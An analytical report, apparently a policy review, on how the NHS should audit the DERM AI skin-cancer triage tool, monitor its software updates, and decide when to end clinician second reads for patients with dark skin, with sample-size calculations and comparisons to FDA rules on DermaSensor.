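The follow-up would take longer. If readers overturned 36% of the audited cases, each trust would have 76 patients to reassess, and about 45 would still need further care after a hospital dermatologist had looked at their photographs. Recalling patients after they have had the all-clear would distress them. The hospital can avoid this by choosing the sample as soon as DERM gives its result and holding those patients' letters until a clinician has read their cases.

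An audit can also catch mistakes unrelated to the algorithm. Dermatologists at one hospital check the patient's identity and the lesion's location against hospital records when they review benign cases. They could also check whether staff recorded the right skin type and whether the lesion was one that DERM is allowed to assess.

### After a software update

DERM changes only when the company releases a new version, so hospitals know when to check whether its accuracy has changed. NHS England told NICE that it could compare performance across updates.

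The comparison has to cover more than cancers. The 2022 update described by Thomas and colleagues cleared many more benign lesions and missed no cancers. But it was worse at flagging lesions that needed a referral, which include actinic keratoses, atypical moles and other pre-malignant lesions. Sensitivity for this group fell from 93.4% to 87.4% at Birmingham and from 94.9% to 89.5% at West Suffolk, and the new version labelled 123 such lesions benign. The drop may be acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms, but hospitals should know about it before they accept the update.

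Before an update goes live, the company can run the old and new versions on the same stored photographs and list every lesion whose label changes from suspicious to benign. Dermatologists can then examine those lesions, which will account for most of the new risk. The stored photographs should include all the known cancers on dark skin. After the launch, a hospital could review every benign label for a few weeks, and do the same when it changes its phones or lenses.

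### When to bring the review back

NHS England's report recommends that hospitals and the company agree in advance what to do if accuracy falls. Its examples include re-reading past cases, auditing more often, and temporarily adding a second read for everyone.

The report's suggested standard, a negative predictive value of 99% for melanoma, is too lenient to trigger that response. In its own data, DERM correctly ruled out melanoma in 26,885 lesions and failed to label 59 of the 835 melanomas as melanoma. If the 59 had risen to about 270, the negative predictive value would still have been 99%, although DERM would have failed to recognise a third of all melanomas. A trigger should therefore use the number of missed cancers or the sensitivity estimated from an audit. One workable set would be:

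| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lesions that DERM labels benign | Below 24% or above 36% in a month, at an average trust that expects 30% | Check the cameras, software and choice of lesions within days |
| Missed invasive melanoma | Any case | Investigate, and re-read recent discharges that share the likely cause |
| Audit across several trusts | 19 or more missed cancers in 3,800 discharges | Restore the second read at every trust using that version |
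| New software, phone or lens | Any change | Review all benign labels for a fixed period |

The first signal is crude, but it needs no biopsy results, so it can reveal a sudden fault long before a patient returns. It would go off by chance alone about once every 20 months.

The hospital or NHS England, not the company, should make the decision. The hospital also needs readers it can call on, because restoring the review would take an average trust about four hours of clinicians' time a week, which is hard to find at short notice if it has already given those hours to other clinics. The trust would also have to re-read the cases of patients who went home before anyone noticed the problem, about 235 for every three months of delay.

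### DERM Zero

All these checks depend on a hospital knowing whom DERM has discharged. In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, which works on an ordinary smartphone without a dermoscopic lens. The user takes one photograph to show where the mole is and another close up. Within seconds, and without a clinician's review, the app returns either "no further action needed" or a referral to the healthcare provider's specialists. The company is offering it to European partners for use in GP surgeries, pharmacies and community settings. Its *Introducing DERM Zero* also describes moving triage from the clinic to the patient's own phone.

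DERM Zero, like DERM, has a European class III mark. The announcement quotes a detection rate of 98%, but that figure comes from surveillance of DERM in clinical services, where staff use a dermoscopic lens. The announcement gives no separate figure for DERM Zero and does not mention skin type or any follow-up of people whom the app clears.

American rules are more restrictive for a similar group of devices. The US regulator, the FDA (2026), moved optical devices for detecting melanoma into a lower risk class but defined them as aids for physicians trained in skin cancer. A pharmacist who sent customers home based on the software's result would be using it outside that definition.

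In a pharmacy, an assistant or the customer would have to enter the skin type, and the pharmacy would need a dermatologist to review the photographs. NICE's guidance requires a local teledermatology service where hospitals use DERM after a GP's referral. Without such a service, a provider could refer everyone with darker skin to a clinic, exclude them from the app, or accept its result unchecked. The first two options would deny them the quick answer the app is meant to provide, and the third would remove the safeguard.

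Follow-up would also be harder. A person could use the app in a pharmacy, see a GP elsewhere a year later and have a melanoma removed at a hospital with no record of the first result. Linking results to a registry would work only if the app had recorded an NHS number or its equivalent, and each country would have to arrange its own linkage.

Audits would also need to be much larger, because cancer will be less common among people who check a mole at a pharmacy than among people whom a GP has urgently referred. If the app missed a cancer in only 0.03% of the people it cleared, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 38,000 audited cases.

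The British Association of Dermatologists warned NICE in 2024 against assuming that a system tested in hospitals would be safe in primary care. Experience with DERM supports this warning. In the four-site evaluation, it cleared 60.1% of cases at a community hub, before any referral to hospital, compared with 31% to 54% at the three hospitals. A community service would therefore send home a larger share of its patients, often without a GP having examined them.

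Before using DERM Zero, a provider should name a dermatology service to read the photographs of people with darker skin and a random sample of everyone else's. It should make skin type and a patient identifier compulsory, send each result to the person's GP, and contact people again after 6 and 18 months. The contract should name who must trace and recall them if the app is found to be missing cancers.

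## What evidence would justify ending the review

The second read for patients with black or brown skin is meant to last while the NHS gathers evidence, but neither NICE nor NHS England has named a figure that would end it. The decision depends mainly on whether DERM is accurate on dark skin. The whole pathway could give these patients safe and timely care even if DERM were inaccurate, because the clinician's check can correct its errors.

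### The AI's accuracy and the pathway's safety

To judge the AI, the NHS needs to know how many biopsy-confirmed cancers were on dark skin and how many of those DERM flagged, with melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma counted separately. It also needs the share of benign lesions that DERM cleared, the software version, and a confirmed skin type for each cancer. Some follow-up of discharged patients is needed too, because cancers that DERM missed would otherwise go uncounted (verification bias).

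Judging the pathway requires data on how many cancers both DERM and the reader missed, how many days passed between photograph and all-clear or biopsy, how many appointments were unnecessary, what share of the patients who should have had a review did not get one, and what patients thought of the pathway.

A high detection rate for the whole pathway doesn't justify ending the review, because some of the detections may come from the readers. Suppose that 100 patients with dark skin have cancer, DERM flags 87, and readers catch 10 of the other 13. The pathway finds 97% of the cancers, but would find only 87% without the review. Delays don't justify ending the review either, because a hospital can shorten them by having readers review cases more often.

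A run of reviews that find no cancer is also weak evidence. If readers checked 1,000 benign labels and found no cancer, the true rate of missed cancers could still be as high as 1 in 270, slightly above the rate second readers found in the four-site evaluation. Those 1,000 reads would require about 3,300 patients with dark skin, and the readers might have missed some cancers themselves.

### How many cancers it takes

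DERM's record of 27 cancers flagged out of 27 gives a lower 95% limit of 87%. A natural goal is to raise that limit to 95%, the company's own target for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma. If DERM misses *m* of *n* cancers, the lower limit *L* is the sensitivity at which so few misses would have only a 2.5% chance of occurring:

Σ C(n, k) (1 − L)^k L^(n − k) = 0.025, summed from k = 0 to m

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* cancers from *n*. With no misses, the formula reduces to L^n = 0.025, so n = ln 0.025 / ln 0.95 = 71.9, and DERM would have to flag 72 cancers in a row. A single miss raises the required number of cancers to 110.

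| Misses allowed | Cancers on dark skin | Patients of all skin types, at DERM's past rate | Patients of all skin types, at the national rate | Chance that a good AI passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 150,000 | 510,000 | 19% |
| 1 | 110 | 230,000 | 790,000 | 28% |
| 3 | 173 | 360,000 | 1.2 million | 44% |
| 11 | 390 | 820,000 | 2.8 million | 81% |

At DERM's past rate of 27 cancers in 1,981 lesions, reaching 72 cancers would require about 5,300 lesions on skin types 5 and 6. If these types make up 3.5% of patients, that means about 150,000 patients overall. Nationally, 0.4% of Black and Asian patients on the urgent pathway turn out to have skin cancer, according to figures that Skin Analytics gave NICE. At that rate, reaching 72 cancers would require 18,000 patients with dark skin and over 500,000 patients overall.

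The last column assumes that DERM's sensitivity on dark skin is 97.7%, the overall figure implied by the company's surveillance study. An AI that good would still fail the 72-cancer test four times out of five, because it would usually miss at least one cancer. A test that it would probably pass needs about 390 cancers.

A lower limit of 90% for sensitivity is a much easier standard to meet. The AI would have to detect all of 36 cancers, or miss no more than three of 85. An AI with a true sensitivity of 97.7% would pass the 85-cancer test 87% of the time.

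### Why the two cancer rates differ

DERM's record includes 27 cancers among 1,981 lesions on skin types 5 and 6, which implies a cancer rate of 1.4%. At the national rate of 0.4%, there would have been about eight, so chance can't explain the difference.

The sources count different things, which may explain part of the gap. English waiting-time statistics usually leave out basal cell carcinomas, which made up more than half of the cancers in the surveillance study. Excluding them might reduce the 27 to about 13. Skin type and ethnicity also describe different groups.

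The more worrying explanation is that staff recorded some white patients as having type 5 or 6 skin. If about 310 of the 1,981 lesions were on white patients, whose national cancer rate is 6.6%, the national rates for the two groups would give 27 cancers, 20 of them on white skin. DERM would then have detected 7 out of 7 cancers on dark skin, which is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 59%. Confirming the skin type of those 27 patients is therefore the easiest useful step, and it requires no new cases.

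A third estimate lies between the two. NHS England told NICE that these groups account for 3 to 4% of patients and about 0.5% of skin cancers in the UK. At that rate, about 48 of the surveillance study's roughly 9,640 cancers over two years would be on dark skin, and reaching 72 would take three years.

### How long it would take

McLauchlan and colleagues counted 150,854 patients over two years, or about 75,000 a year. If the 18 trusts in the South East rollout are of average size and new to DERM, they would bring the annual total to about 133,000.

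| Target | At 75,000 patients a year | At 133,000 patients a year |
|---|---|---|
| 72 cancers, DERM's past rate | 2 years | 1 year |
| 72 cancers, national rate | 7 years | 4 years |
| 72 melanomas, DERM's past rate | 11 years | 6 years |
| 72 melanomas, national rate | 38 years | 21 years |

Between May 2025 and May 2028, DERM might assess about 310,000 patients, of whom about 10,900 would have type 5 or 6 skin. These patients would have about 149 cancers at DERM's past rate, or 44 at the national rate. If there were 44 cancers and DERM missed none, the lower confidence limit on its sensitivity would be 92%. Whether the NHS reaches 72 cancers by NICE's deadline therefore depends on the cancer rate among these patients, which the company could already calculate from its own records.

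These figures rely on several simplifications, which mostly make them optimistic. They count one DERM-assessed lesion for every patient in the surveillance study, but DERM assessed only 116,419 lesions. Correcting for that would lengthen every time in the table by about 30%. The figures also depend on somebody eventually discovering every cancer, staff recording skin type correctly, and DERM not changing. Strictly, each new version restarts the count. The 27 cancers so far probably span more than one version, and NHS England told NICE that it wanted data on the most recent software.

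Collecting enough melanomas takes longer because they make up only about 18% of the cancers in the company's data, so finding 72 would mean finding about 400 cancers of all kinds. The share on dark skin may differ, particularly because DERM doesn't assess palms and soles. Even if every trust in England used DERM on three-quarters of its urgent referrals, finding 72 melanomas would take almost two years at DERM's past rate and six years at the national rate. A test on all cancers combined could finish much sooner, but DERM could pass it by being excellent at basal cell carcinoma while being poor at melanoma.

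### NICE's evidence plan

NICE originally listed three evidence gaps that the company had to fill before the committee could recommend DERM for routine use: DERM's accuracy compared with teledermatology, its accuracy on black or brown skin, and its effect on the number of face-to-face appointments. In March 2026, NICE moved the comparison with teledermatology to a list of evidence that would help but was not required.

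Two essential evidence gaps remain in the current plan: DERM's accuracy on skin types 5 and 6, and its effect on the care pathway compared with teledermatology alone. The second gap covers referral rates, workload, costs, time to diagnosis or discharge, and the share of lesions that DERM can assess. NICE rates the evidence on both gaps as limited and the evidence on the downgraded comparison as "good indirect evidence".

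That rating is reasonable for white patients, but the downgrade matters more for everyone else. Without a comparison between DERM and dermatologists reading the same photographs, the committee could learn that DERM catches 93% of cancers on dark skin and still not know whether a dermatologist would do better.

NICE suggests two study designs. In a cohort study, researchers would follow patients at services that use DERM and at similar teledermatology services that don't, and adjust for differences between the patients. In a before-and-after study, a service would record its referrals, face-to-face appointments, biopsies and cancers before introducing DERM, and again once staff have had time to learn to use it.

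Both designs suit the question about the pathway, because every patient has a waiting time to compare. They are much weaker for measuring accuracy, because an average trust would assess about 113 patients with darker skin a year and find one or two cancers among them, too few to compare missed cancers between trusts. Measuring accuracy requires combining every confirmed case in the country, and NICE names the national cancer registry as one possible source.

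The March update also calls for data on DERM both as an autonomous tool and with a clinician's review. For patients with skin types 5 and 6, the company can supply only the second kind, because the same guidance requires a review for all of them. Researchers can still measure the software's accuracy, since DERM labels each case before the reviewer sees it. But no one will know how much sooner these patients would get the all-clear without a review, or whether they would trust it, until some of them go without one.

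The company is responsible for collecting and analysing the data. NICE checks after six months that agreements are in place, and then once a year. NHS England has set up an independent data oversight group to support the work. If the data are late or unlikely to fill the gaps, NICE can extend the period or withdraw the guidance. Withdrawal would remove the recommendation for all patients, including the 96.5% whose skin types the gap does not concern, as well as NICE's request for a second read.

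NICE does not specify a number of cancers, a minimum sensitivity or an acceptable margin of error. In the 2024 consultation, Skin Analytics questioned whether it was ethical to deny access to DERM "for an indefinite period" while data accumulated. Another respondent asked, "How much information is sufficient information?" NHS England proposed human review until the main stakeholders agreed that autonomous use was safe enough, which also does not specify how much evidence is needed.

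Without a numerical threshold, people tend to end a review when they feel confident. The trust in rural East Anglia ended its second read after almost 9,000 cases, before NICE asked for a second read for patients with dark skin. If the trust's patients resembled those in West Suffolk, where staff recorded 0.4% as having type 5 or 6 skin, DERM assessed dark skin in only about 36 of those cases, and probably none of the 36 was a cancer.

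### Faster ways to get the evidence

Pooling data across countries is the most obvious option. It assumes that every country uses the same version of DERM with the same lenses, records skin type the same way, and refers patients at a similar stage of disease. If patients elsewhere see a doctor later, their cancers will be larger and easier to recognise, so DERM will appear more accurate than it would in England. A country with many dark-skinned patients may also contribute fewer cancers than expected if most of its melanomas are on the soles.

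DermTech, an American company that sells a genetic test for suspicious moles, faced the same shortage. Dermatology Times' *DermTech's 2-GEP Assay Succeeds at Guiding Biopsy Decision-Making for Ambiguous Skin Lesions* reports that the test's first validation included four cases in skin types 4 to 6. The company then used a registry covering 73 practices. But doctors monitored most lesions that tested negative instead of biopsying them, so a slow-growing melanoma could have been counted as a correct negative.

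Testing DERM on a set of stored photographs that includes many cancers would be quicker, because nobody would have to wait for rare cases. Hospitals could search their archives for photographs of biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin, and the company could run DERM on all of them in a day. This is also the only realistic way to study melanoma separately. The test assumes that the photographs match those DERM normally receives, that the company never used them in training, and that the cancers are typical. The last assumption is the weakest, because an archive contains only cancers that a doctor recognised. The test also couldn't measure how many patients DERM would clear in practice.

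Bayesian borrowing adds part of the evidence on lighter skin to the evidence on dark skin. In a simple version, analysts choose a weight *w* and count each cancer on lighter skin as *w* of a cancer on dark skin. Outside types 5 and 6, the company's record was 3,581 cancers flagged and 100 missed. If the analysts start with no opinion about DERM's sensitivity, their estimate follows the distribution

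Beta(1 + 27 + 3,581w, 1 + 100w)

| Weight on each lighter-skin case | Cancers borrowed | Lower 95% limit for dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 87.7% |
| 1% | 37 | 91.7% |
| 5% | 184 | 94.6% |
| 10% | 368 | 95.4% |

A weight of 10% would meet the 95% goal today without one new cancer on dark skin, which should count against using the method here. The borrowed cases outnumber those on dark skin by almost 14 to 1, and borrowing them assumes that DERM performs similarly on both groups, which is what is in doubt. More complex versions reduce the weight automatically if the two groups' results differ, but 27 cancers are enough to reveal only a large difference. A weight of 1% or less, fixed before anyone sees the new data, would be defensible as a supplement.

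Paired reading has DERM and a dermatologist assess the same photographs independently. It answers a different question, whether DERM is about as good as the person who would replace it, and it makes better use of each cancer because both readers face the same cases. Only cancers that one catches and the other misses affect the comparison. If the two are equally accurate and disagree on a share *d* of cancers, an 80% chance of ruling out a deficit of δ takes roughly

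n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

If readers and DERM disagree on 6% of cancers and the margin is five percentage points, a paired comparison needs about 190 cancers, so pairing doesn't solve the shortage. It also assumes that readers can't see DERM's label and that the final diagnosis doesn't depend on either the readers or DERM.

Of the four, stored photographs offer the largest gain for melanoma, and paired reading gives the most from patients whom the NHS already sees.

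### The American condition on DermaSensor

The United States has allowed a skin cancer device onto the market while this gap remains. In January 2024, the FDA completed its review of DermaSensor, a handheld device that shines light on a lesion, analyses the reflected light and returns either "Investigate Further" or "Monitor" (FDA, 2024). Unlike DERM, DermaSensor never discharges patients. It helps doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer patients aged 40 or over.

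Innolitics' *DEN230008* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence. In the main study, 30 primary care doctors in the US and Australia enrolled 1,005 people with 1,579 suspicious lesions and biopsied every lesion. The device flagged 95.5% of the cancers and severely atypical moles but correctly identified only 20.7% of the harmless lesions.

Patients with skin types 4 to 6 had 12 melanomas, counting severely atypical moles. The device caught 10, and doctors working without it caught 8. The FDA thought this suggested a margin of safety. With so few cases, the device's true sensitivity could be from about 52% to 98%. In a separate test with photographs, doctors' sensitivity on type 4 skin fell from 72.7% to 57.8% once they saw the device's result, though this was based on two lesions.

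Data on skin type also need careful interpretation. Of the 1,005 participants, 128 had type 5 or 6 skin, but only 29 participants overall did not identify as white. At least 99 of the 128 therefore identified as white, though some may have been Hispanic people with brown skin. Pooled data on "types 5 and 6" could come mostly from people who tan easily.

The FDA responded with a warning on the label that there is less data on melanoma in skin types 4 to 6, and that doctors should decide on referral for these patients mainly from their own clinical concern. According to Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation*, the FDA also requires the company to test the device further in groups representative of the US population, including groups with few melanomas in the earlier studies.

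That follow-up study is small. FindATrial's *Evaluating the DermaSensor device for detecting melanoma* lists a target of 396 people at two sites, in Florida and North Carolina, both still recruiting. MedPath's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study* lists the device's sensitivity as the main outcome. Neither listing mentions a quota for skin type. The study began in October 2024, and BiotechHunter's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study* gives April 2027 as the date for the main results and September 2027 for the end.

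If melanoma is as common as in the first study, 396 people would add about five melanomas in skin types 4 to 6, including about three in types 5 and 6. The number could be higher, because everyone in the new study has a lesion that looks like a possible melanoma. But unless the company deliberately recruits people with darker skin, the study will barely narrow the gap in evidence.

The FDA's advisers had foreseen this, and minutes published by the FDA (2022) record a concern that companies might lose the motivation to collect data from darker-skinned people once their products were on sale. A legal duty to carry out follow-up studies doesn't guarantee prompt results. FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* lists 22 active orders, 12 of them delayed. It covers studies ordered under a different power and doesn't include DermaSensor's.

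The FDA's later order, which covers aids for doctors trained in skin cancer but not triage, is stricter in some respects. *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (Federal Register, 2026) requires manufacturers to show at least 90% sensitivity for the lesions most likely to spread, or justify a lower figure. They must analyse results by skin type and name on the label any group for which they have not validated the device. They must also collect data after launch unless the FDA decides that the earlier evidence is enough.

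The 90% minimum applies to the device as a whole, so a manufacturer could meet it after testing the device on only a few melanomas on dark skin. NICE's arrangement protects the individual patient better, because a clinician checks every lesion the device labels benign. The American order is better on disclosure and in setting a numerical minimum.

### A protocol for withdrawing the review in stages

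Some clinicians in the four-site evaluation were nervous about losing the second read, but Unity Insights and the University of Surrey told NICE that these clinicians did not rule out ending it as more data accumulated. A protocol can turn that openness into a commitment to end the second read if the data justify it. NICE and NHS England would publish the protocol before anyone analyses the new data, and the independent oversight group, not the company, would hold the records and do the analysis.

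| Stage | Who has a second read | Evidence to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Full review | Every patient with type 5 or 6 skin and a benign label | At most 3 misses in 85 consecutive NHS cancers, and at most 3 in 85 melanomas from stored photographs |
| 2. Partial review | Three in four of these patients, chosen at random | At most 11 misses in 390 cancers, and no sign of harm among patients discharged without a review |
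| 3. Routine audit | The same random sample as for other skin types | None, but the review returns if accuracy falls |

The first stage requires a lower limit of only 90%, because most patients would still have a review in the second stage. An AI that catches 96.9% of melanomas, as DERM did in the surveillance study, would pass the melanoma test 73% of the time. Collecting 85 suitable photographs would probably require hospitals in several countries, since the 22 sites in the DermaSensor study found only seven melanomas and severely atypical moles on skin types 5 and 6.

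The second stage would provide evidence that the NHS can't collect under the present rule. When the photograph is taken, a lottery would assign three-quarters of the patients who agreed to take part to a review. Comparing them with the rest would show how much waiting and how many appointments the review causes. To avoid verification bias, analysts would count cancers only in the group assigned to a review, so evidence would build up more slowly.

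Ending the review would add a small risk. At 133,000 patients a year, about 350 people with dark skin would go home without a review each year. If DERM's sensitivity were only 90%, one or two of them would have a missed cancer at DERM's past rate, and a second reader would probably have caught one. The hospital should photograph these patients' lesions again after six months.

Besides the independent check of skin types, three details need fixing in advance:

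- After a software update, the earlier cases still count only if the new version flags every stored cancer that the old one flagged.
- The oversight group tests each criterion once, at the stated number of cancers. If it instead checked for a 95% lower limit after 72, 110, 142 and 173 cancers and stopped at the first success, an AI with a true sensitivity of exactly 95% would have a 5.6% chance of passing, more than double the intended 2.5%.
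- Bad results also have consequences. Nine or more misses in the first 72 cancers would be strong evidence that sensitivity is below 95%. The review would then continue until the company had improved DERM and started a new count.

The data may never suffice, so the protocol also needs a rule for that case. At the national cancer rate, collecting data on 390 cancers would take about 21 years, even after the South East rollout. In May 2028, NICE should publish the number of confirmed cancers and the date each target will be reached at the current pace. If stage 1 is incomplete, NICE should extend it once, for three years.

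If the targets still have not been met in 2031, NICE should decide openly whether to make the review permanent, rather than let it lapse because time has run out or continue it as a "temporary" measure. An average trust would do only about 34 second reads a year, which favours keeping the review as long as hospitals complete each read within two working days. Patients who have been told how limited the evidence is could then choose, as white patients already can, to accept DERM's answer without waiting for a clinician.
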